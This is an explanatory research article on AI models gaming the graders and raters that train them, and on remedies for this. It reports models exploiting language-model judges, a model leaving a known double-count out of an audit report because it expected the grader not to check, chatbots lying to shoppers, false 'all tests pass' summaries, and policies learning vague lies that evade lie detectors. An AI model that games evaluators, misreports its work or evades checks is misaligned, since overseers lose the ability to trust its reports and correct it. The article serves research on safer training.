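With 50 tokens per episode, even occasional decoding errors can affect many episodes. If the decoder falsely mentioned a grader at one token in 200, independently each time, about 22% of episodes would contain at least one false mention. Claude's review should remove some of these. Comparing kinds of training task also helps, because random false mentions would appear in all of them.

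Anthropic had sorted its coding environments by how likely the model was to exploit a language-model grader. Both kinds of awareness were much more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. The card gives the rates only in a chart. Digital Applied (2026), a business blog, puts the rates in high-risk episodes at about 24% for grader awareness of any kind and 6% for the exploitative kind.

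### Checking the decoder with probes

The researchers checked these results with contrastive probes, which don't use the decoder. They recorded the model's activations at the end of a plain prompt, "The Assistant is writing code:", and at the end of versions that mentioned grading, such as one in which a language model would judge the style. Subtracting the first from the second gives a direction $v$ that stands for the added idea. For each sampled token $t$ with activations $a_t$, the probe's score is

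$$\cos\big(a_t - \bar a,\; v\big), \qquad v = a_{\text{graded}} - a_{\text{plain}}$$

where $\bar a$ is the average over all the collected activations. A higher score means that the activations differ from the average more nearly in the direction of "someone will grade this".

Scores were higher in the high-risk environments, but this could reflect some other difference between the tasks, such as more talk about style. Within those environments, scores were also higher for the episodes the decoder had marked as grader-aware, which is harder to explain that way.

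Neither method is precise. When Anthropic used probes, decoding and follow-up questions to measure a related property, awareness of being tested, the results correlated only weakly. Claude also helped judge what another Claude model's activations meant. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier card, warns that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. Anthropic also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features, but could not measure grader awareness with them. It suspects that the tool or its own interpretation of the features was at fault.

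Grader awareness rose over training in the high-risk environments, and nominal awareness rose more than exploitative awareness. A monitor that read only the written reasoning also recorded an increase, though it flagged far fewer episodes than the decoder did. The monitor measured something slightly different, because it looked for references to instructions that were not in the task.

Later cards give more examples but no comparable rates. For Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), a Claude-based investigator decoded transcripts that other monitors had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. Anthropic listed a task "represented as a graded evaluation" first among the top categories of finding. Because the transcripts were preselected, they can't be used to estimate how common this is. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a review of a later card, reports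 that Anthropic again found cases where the model was aware of being evaluated but did not write this down.

### Turning the grader representation down

A representation can be present in a model's activations without affecting its output. To test whether this one had any effect, Anthropic used steering, which changes the activations while the model is writing. The researchers built three directions in the same way as the probes: one for being graded in a training environment, one for exploiting a judge, and one for using a style that exploits a judge. On a random sample of the high-risk tasks, they then steered the activations away from each direction, gently enough that output quality hardly suffered.

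They measured three habits of presentation: flagging minor decisions as judgement calls, drawing attention to its own good conduct, and declaring that it had followed the user's instructions. Steering made all three less common. It also lowered the reward for behaviour, and the most specific direction lowered it the most. The content of the solutions seemed to change little, though the researchers did not measure this. They also saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour.

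This is better evidence than a correlation, but it has two explanations. The model may declare its obedience because it expects a judge to like that, in which case the steering reduced the habit by weakening the expectation. Or the steering may have suppressed the style directly. The most specific direction came from a prompt about "a style that explicitly exploits an LLM judge". If the model associates that phrase with self-congratulating prose, steering away from the direction would reduce such prose whatever the model expected. The direction whose prompt mentions only grading, and not style, is a cleaner test.

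Anthropic also decoded transcripts from its own staff's use of the model and found little grader awareness, so the awareness depends on something about the training tasks. To find out what, the researchers made some training prompts look more like real use by rewriting the user's message and borrowing elements of a deployment setup. The presentation habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness decreased only modestly, so some of the habits must depend on other features of the prompt.

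A worse possibility is that learning to satisfy graders makes a model more willing to exploit whatever criteria define success. Anthropic found no sign of this in its alignment tests but did not test it directly. For that, it suggests steering a model towards grader awareness and checking whether it cheats more. The alignment tests are weaker evidence because models may recognise them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

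### Pursuit of reward or leftover habit

These findings have started a dispute about what models learn from reinforcement learning. One side holds that models work out what their grader rewards and adapt to it. The other side accepts that this happens on tasks that look like tests, but thinks that most of the odd behavior people see in ordinary use comes from fixed habits, which training once rewarded and which persist even where they earn no reward. A fixed habit is sense 1 of playing the evaluator, a habit that certain cues set off is sense 2, and adapting to beliefs about the grader is sense 3.

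The best evidence for adaptation is Højmark and colleagues' finding that a late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour when they reversed what it believed its grader rewarded. A habit that didn't depend on the grader's preferences would not have changed. The Opus 5 card adds a suggestive case. The model was auditing expenses and noticed that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same tokens, the decoder produced "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care", although the prompt had not mentioned a grader. The final report contained the double-counted total and no note.

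The case for habit rests largely on behaviours that continue after they stop working. Some regular users of Fable 5 complain that it keeps using stock phrases they have objected to. The model can explain accurately why a phrase irritates the reader, then use it again. A model trying to please the reader, or to please a judge who cared about the reader's reaction, ought to stop. These are anecdotes, but they fit the experiment in which Anthropic changed the training prompts and the habits declined much more clearly than awareness of a grader did.

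The usefulness of models in ordinary work is also evidence against the idea that they pursue reward everywhere. Someone who asks for advice on designing a program has no answer key or scoring function. A model that treated every request as a graded test would waste effort looking for them, and users would notice. The low rates that Schoen and Nitishinskaya found in real traffic are further evidence against the idea. Their few confirmed cases are harder to classify, because a model that reasons about oversight without recognising that it is in deployment may be following a habit of thought from training, or it may be pursuing reward because it is mistaken about where it is.

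Those who favour adaptation can reasonably reply that a model tracking its grader should behave differently when it sees no sign of one, so its good conduct in conversation doesn't show that it lacks the tendency. Developers probably also train on realistic requests, with language models scoring the answers against detailed criteria. On such tasks, the model may expect its grader to reward sensible help. Some users also report that models cheat in everyday programming, especially on long, difficult jobs that the models do unsupervised.

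That last observation suggests another possible explanation. Tests and training tasks often run for a long time without a person checking in, while ordinary requests tend to be short and closely supervised, so length and supervision might matter more than whether a task looks graded. Some users have made a comparison that bears on this. They report that a model given a numerical score to raise tends to focus narrowly on the number and exploit its flaws, but that describing the same criteria without a score brings the results closer to what they want. Nobody appears to have tested this systematically.

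Two other findings don't clearly support either side. According to the review of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic's models attempt to cheat in 20–28% of training episodes. Mythos 5.1 was at the low end of that range, yet earned reward by cheating only 0.06% of the time. That looks like a habit that now rarely earns reward, but a model pursuing reward would also keep trying if failed attempts carried no penalty. For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic also sampled 350 transcripts from tests of cyber and AI research skills. In 16 of them, the model found a way to score more points with a grader but declined to use it, in some cases because it considered this "gaming" the test. A model that pursued reward crudely would have taken the points, but a subtler one might have declined because it expected a penalty.

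### A test that would separate them

The two sides predict different behaviour from a model that learns its most frequent habit is no longer rewarded. Researchers could use invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, to teach one copy of a model that its judge rewards declarations of obedience and another copy that the judge penalises them. Both copies would then do the same tasks twice, once presented like a training exercise and once like an ordinary request. The table uses invented figures to illustrate the share of answers each side would expect to contain such a declaration.

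| Explanation | Looks graded, judge rewards it | Looks graded, judge penalises it | Ordinary request, judge rewards it | Ordinary request, judge penalises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Habit set off by graded-looking tasks | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Adapting to the grader | 40% | 5% | 10% | 10% |

The last row holds only if the model expects no grader when it handles an ordinary request. If it does expect one, the documents should change its behaviour on those requests too.

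Anthropic's results are already evidence against the first row, at least for the habits it measured, because making the prompts look more like real use reduced those habits. The results can't distinguish between the other two rows, because Anthropic varied how the task looked and how strongly the model represented a grader, but not what the model believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues did vary that belief, though mainly for coding style choices and broken promises rather than for the phrases that annoy users.

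To prevent belief transfer, the documents should state that users don't care either way, and the researchers should confirm that each copy has learned what its judge rewards. Tasks should have the same length and supervision in both presentations. The same experiment could then test other behaviour, such as leaving a known error out of a report, because a model that repeats its stock phrases from habit might still decide what to disclose by predicting what its grader will check.

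## Arranging the rating so that misleading the rater pays less

Training rewards shape both a model that predicts what its grader will check and a model that only repeats old habits, so developers can change those rewards without first finding out which kind they have. They can give raters better evidence, ask for the rating after the consequences have appeared, train a checker alongside the policy, or look for the evaluator's weak points before the policy finds them. They can also keep the rating as it is and change how training uses it, by modelling the rater's beliefs or correcting for the policy's effect on the next reward model.

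### Better evidence for the rater

More time and better tools help raters less than one might expect. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors review code written by ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years of Python experience, could run the code and look things up, and took about 50 minutes per answer. They still caught far fewer planted bugs than OpenAI's language models did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs.

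The most useful of those models was CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to quote passages from an answer and explain what was wrong with them. To create its training examples, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and recorded each one, so they knew what to look for when they ranked the model's critiques. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

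OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic claimed to find a problem, a second rater read the answer together with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the gap may come from selection, because the raters with critiques saw only answers that the critic had flagged.

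Critic models also invent problems, and longer critiques catch more real bugs but contain more imaginary ones. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT were about as thorough as the model alone and reported fewer invented problems. McAleese and colleagues lacked the resources to compare a policy trained on assisted ratings with one trained on unassisted ratings, which is the experiment that matters most here. They warn that a critic may remove some human biases but add new, consistent ones that a policy could exploit.

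*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a later study at Google DeepMind, tested which parts of an AI assistant's output help raters. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker that searched the web correctly judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, its accuracy was only 60.5%, so people had something to add.

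Unassisted raters were right about these difficult sentences 69.3% of the time. Raters who saw the fact-checker's search results and quotations from web pages were right 73.3% of the time. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict removed the benefit, because raters did much better than they would have alone when the verdict was correct but worse when it was wrong. With only the search results and quotations, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right and did not fall where it was wrong. Showing two opposed arguments, as in a debate, made no difference in either case, perhaps because raters ignored them.

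Jain and colleagues then used the fact-checker's verdict for sentences where it was confident and a majority vote of raters for the rest. This combination reached 89.3% with unassisted raters and 91.3% with raters who had the quotations. The difference overstates the benefit of the quotations, because the unassisted ratings came from an earlier round and raters improved with practice. In a later round, the combination reached 90.3% with unassisted raters. Quotations no longer helped these practised raters, and the full display, with verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate.

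Neither study trained a policy against the assisted raters. Such training would reward false claims that a quick search appears to support, so the raters' accuracy on today's answers is weak evidence of how long the advantage would last.

### Rating after the consequences have appeared

A shopper who has just talked to a helpful-sounding chatbot can rate the conversation, but doesn't yet know whether the television works as described. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two values that such a rating could reflect. Let $z$ be the shopper's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the world, and $U(s,z)$ the benefit the shopper gets by acting on that state of mind. In simplified form, the two values are

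$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

The foresight value averages over the shopper's beliefs, $b$, which the chatbot has influenced. The hindsight value averages over a distribution $P$ that doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. The chatbot can still raise the hindsight value by changing what the shopper does, which is what advice should do.

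Suppose the shopper needs an 8K screen and no television in the shop has one. Liang and colleagues score buying an unsuitable product as −1, buying nothing as 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product as 1. The chatbot falsely claims that the cheapest model has an 8K screen, and the shopper is 95% convinced. The foresight value is then $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90$, while the hindsight value is −1. An honest answer leads the shopper to buy nothing, so both values are 0. The lie therefore earns a higher reward than the honest answer when training uses foresight, but a lower one when it uses hindsight.

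Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models as shopping assistants. A larger Llama model played the shoppers, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback. When the simulated shoppers rated the assistants immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the true benefit to them fell below zero. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the simulated shopper learned how the purchase had turned out before giving a rating. The researchers also tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios.

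| Average result for human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings are almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either one. The chatbots differ widely in the other rows. This is unusually direct evidence for a remedy, because real people used the trained models and the researchers knew which products met their needs.

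The setting is still a shop with a complete table of product features. The simulator must not rely on the chatbot's claims, so Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of its prompt. They argue that errors in the simulator then do little harm, because the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the user's beliefs. But the chatbot could still steer users towards choices whose outcomes the simulator overrates.

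Hindsight also covers only the outcomes that people see. In the human study, shoppers who bought nothing received no further information. Hindsight would therefore do little to protect against a chatbot that talks people out of good purchases. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant similarly learned to talk users out of trips when a filter blocked its false confirmations. Waiting for real consequences avoids the simulator's mistakes but delays the feedback, and some consequences take years to appear.

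### A checker that trains alongside the policy

Developers can train the policy to write answers that are easier to judge, instead of helping people to judge difficult ones. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover should always be convincing, but the prompt assigns it either a helpful role, in which it should reach the right answer, or a sneaky role, in which it should reach a wrong one.

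Each round begins with the verifier. It trains to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, so old tricks stay in its training data. The prover then trains against this verifier. Let $V'$ be a solution's score minus the average score of the solutions that the prover wrote to the same problem in the same role. The reward is

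$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

When a sneaky solution earns a high reward, the next verifier is trained on it as an example of a convincing mistake. Kirchner and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of the game, where the verifier commits first and the prover gives its best response, equilibrium requires the verifier to accept every correct solution from the helpful prover and reject every incorrect solution from any prover. This guarantee does not extend to real networks, but over the rounds the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a convincing mistake.

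Seventy-five contractors made 15,983 judgements of solutions, with up to 45 seconds for each, to test whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. A prover trained only for correct answers became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, and the contractors judged them less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over successive rounds. By the end, contractors judged them about as accurately as those of the starting model, which was much worse at maths than the helpful prover.

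Training the prover to be legible made it less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only for correctness. The researchers used a single text as both the model's working and its proof, and they suggest that separating the two might avoid the tax.

They also report that people found later sneaky solutions harder to catch, but this finding comes from a pilot with only ten contractors. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result. The larger test did not include the sneaky prover's solutions.

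The game can fail if the helpful and sneaky provers develop recognisably different styles, because the verifier can then learn to tell the styles apart without learning to check any maths. This happened with an alternative reward that put giving the answer each role required (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) ahead of persuading the verifier. The game can also fail if the verifier is too small or too large. Verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power worked. One with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

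The method also needs known correct answers for training. Because both roles share the same network, anyone who deploys the helpful prover also deploys a model trained to deceive people when prompted to.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, took up the suggestion to separate the working from the proof. They first trained a solver only for correctness. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them, while keeping the final answer the same. A sneaky translator again supplied convincing mistakes.

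| Model | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also note that the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score. The solver was still wrong 43% of the time, and a faithful translator has to argue for those wrong answers too, so the method relies on the verifier to reject them. A readable proof written afterwards also may not show how the solver reached its answer.

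Researchers have applied the same idea to programming, where running the code can replace the answer key. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains a code critic together with the model that writes the code, so the critic sees the model's changing mixture of programs. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) trains critics on records of people working with coding agents, where there is often no clear test of success. It recommends using a critic's score as one signal among many, because relying on it alone could lead to reward hacking.

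### Finding the weak points first

A reward model's mistakes are easier to fix before a policy has learned to exploit them, but it is hard to find them without asking people to label everything. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. An answer that one model scores highly and another scores poorly is therefore a good place to look for mistakes.

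Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to produce such answers. Let $R_1$ be the score from the reward model under attack, $R_2$ the score from another reward model, and $T$ the average score that ordinary answers to the prompt receive from $R_1$. The attacking policy earns

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

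where $\lambda$ sets how much a low second score counts and $C$ is large enough to make the lower line always worse. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. Some of the high-scoring answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

The researchers then paired about 1,000 of these answers with ordinary ones, automatically labelled the ordinary answer as better, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Policies could then train against the repaired reward model for three times as many steps before they began to exploit it.

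The method depends on the two reward models disagreeing. If both learned from hurried raters who approve made-up quotations, both will score those quotations highly, and the attacking policy won't be rewarded for writing them. The method therefore suits failures like the confident phrase repeated ten times, which a reward model scores highly but people would not. It helps much less with errors that the reward models learned from people.

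Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, also search for disagreement, but they use it to choose which comparisons people should label. They trained two policies against five preference models. One, the Leader, writes an answer that should leave little room for disagreement. The other, the Follower, reads it and writes an alternative that makes the models disagree as much as possible about which answer is better.

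Disagreement among the five models was a useful sign of error. Formenti and colleagues treated another language model's judgements as correct. The five models' average prediction matched those judgements 92.0% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where the models agreed most, and 59.4% of the time on the tenth where they disagreed most. Of the comparisons that the trained players generated, 9.6% both exceeded a high disagreement threshold and were errors, compared with 4.4% for untrained players.

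It is less clear whether this saves human effort. The untrained players produced more errors overall (34.3% of comparisons, against 19.4%). By definition, about 10% of their comparisons exceeded the threshold, so roughly 44% of those flagged comparisons were errors, against 29.7% for the trained players. If generating text is cheap and human labels are expensive, a developer would find more errors per label by sampling many answers from the untrained players and labelling the ones with the most disagreement.

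The errors that the trained players found might still be more useful, because the players were searching for them, as an exploiting policy would. Testing this would require correcting the preference models with each set of errors and comparing the results, which Formenti and colleagues leave for later.

### One coding report under each arrangement

Suppose a coding assistant has fixed most of a bug, but one test still fails. The rater reads only the assistant's summary. An honest summary mentions the failing test, and a false one claims that everything works. Suppose an honest summary earns a reward of 1, a false summary that nobody catches earns 2, and a summary that the rater believes to be false earns −1. These values come from *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) and represent a rater who prefers good news but dislikes being lied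 to.

If the rater catches a share $d$ of false reports and wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest ones, the expected rewards are

$$\text{honest} = 1 - 2f, \qquad \text{false} = 2 - 3d$$

Honest reports score higher on average than false ones when $3d - 2f > 1$. With no false alarms ($f = 0$), the rater has to catch more than a third of false reports ($d > 1/3$). The rates in the table are invented.

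| What the rating is based on | Honest reports flagged | False reports caught | Reward for honest report | Reward for false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary alone | 0% | 0% | 1 | 2 |
| The summary and a critic's comments | 20% | 40% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The summary and the test log | 0% | 90% | 1 | −0.7 |
| An outcome simulated from the summary | 0% | 0% | 1 | 2 |
| What happened in a week of use | 5% | 70% | 0.9 | −0.1 |
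| A trained checker, first round | 10% | 20% | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| The checker after retraining on false reports | 10% | 60% | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The critic catches more than a third of the false reports, but lying still gets better ratings on average, because the critic also invents problems in honest reports, which lowers their ratings. The test log solves the problem with almost no extra work, so it makes sense to look for such a record before building anything elaborate. The simulated outcome is useless if the simulator is given only the summary, because it then simulates the working program that the summary describes. A week of real use doesn't expose every failure, and some users blame an honest report for an unrelated fault.

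The retrained checker's 60% catch rate is an average, so it can hide a kind of lie that still earns more than honesty. Suppose half of the false reports in its test set are explicit ("all tests pass") and half are vague ("resolved the reported issue and cleaned up the module"). The checker catches 90% of the explicit ones and 30% of the vague ones. An explicit lie then earns −0.7 and a vague one earns 1.1, compared with 0.8 for honesty. An adversarial search before training could find the vague wording. If retraining on those examples raised the catch rate for vague reports to 60%, they would earn 0.2, and honesty would earn more than either kind of lie.

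### How penalties select for lies that escape

If nobody runs that search, training the policy will find the vague wording. Suppose that of every 100 reports the starting model writes, 50 are honest, 40 are explicit lies and 10 are vague. The earlier formula for the trained policy, with the expected rewards above, then gives these shares for two strengths of the drift penalty, $\beta$.

| | Honest | Explicit lies | Vague lies | Lies caught |
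|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50 | 40 | 10 | 39 |
| After training, $\beta = 0.5$ | 71 | 3 | 26 | 10 |
| After training, $\beta = 0.1$ | 20 | 0 | 80 | 24 |

With the stronger drift penalty, the checker reduces lies from 50 to 29. With the weaker one, lies rise to 80 while the number caught falls from 39 to 24, so a developer who counted only caught lies would conclude that the model had become more honest. The penalty eliminated explicit lies but made the remaining lies harder to detect.

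Cundy and Gleave found that training with a lie detector can produce either honest policies or policies that evade the detector. They built about 65,000 examples in which an assistant could answer truthfully or contradict the information in its prompt. They trained the detector on the original model's activations for 5% of the examples, then used its results to determine how simulated raters labelled the rest. Some policies that learned by trying out their own answers lied more than 85% of the time and evaded the detector. The same method produced honest policies when the detector caught enough lies or the penalty for drifting from the original model was strong enough. Policies that learned only from a fixed set of answer pairs lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates, probably because they had less opportunity to discover new lies.

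The detector caught about 35% of lies when its threshold allowed almost no false alarms. By the formula above, a typical lie would then earn 0.95, already slightly less than the truth. But training can move a policy towards the lies that the detector misses, so the average catch rate is a poor predictor of what the policy will learn. Catching 99.8% of lies meant flagging a quarter of truthful answers.

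These results come from small Llama models that developers had already trained to be honest, and they cover only a narrow kind of lie that directly contradicts the prompt. Real raters may also dislike a lie more, or a frank admission less, than the chosen rewards imply. But the mechanism applies to any check that feeds into training, including a critic, a filter or a trained verifier. Developers can guard against it by keeping one good check out of training and using it only to measure. If the training checks catch fewer lies while the separate check finds as many as before, the policy is learning to evade the training checks.

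### Which remedies reach which kind of playing

The experiments above mostly concern selection. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover comes closest to deliberate deception, because it was prompted to hide a flaw, but nobody tested whether it held beliefs about the verifier. None of the studies varied a policy's beliefs about its evaluator, so the last row of the table is inferred from the argument rather than measured.

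| Sense of playing the evaluator | Remedies that reach it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training selects outputs that fit the evaluator's errors | Adversarial search for the reward model's own errors; better evidence and hindsight ratings for the raters' errors; a trained checker where an answer key exists | Errors that every evaluator shares, and old habits until further training removes them |
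| 2. Output varies with cues about who is judging | Evidence and hindsight for the raters who are easiest to mislead, not just for the average rater; adversarial search that varies the user's profile as well as the answer | Bad treatment of a small group whose ratings nobody checks |
| 3. The model acts on beliefs about the evaluator | Checks that the model cannot predict; ratings based on outcomes that its words cannot change; a separate check kept out of training | Misleading answers wherever the model believes that nobody will check |
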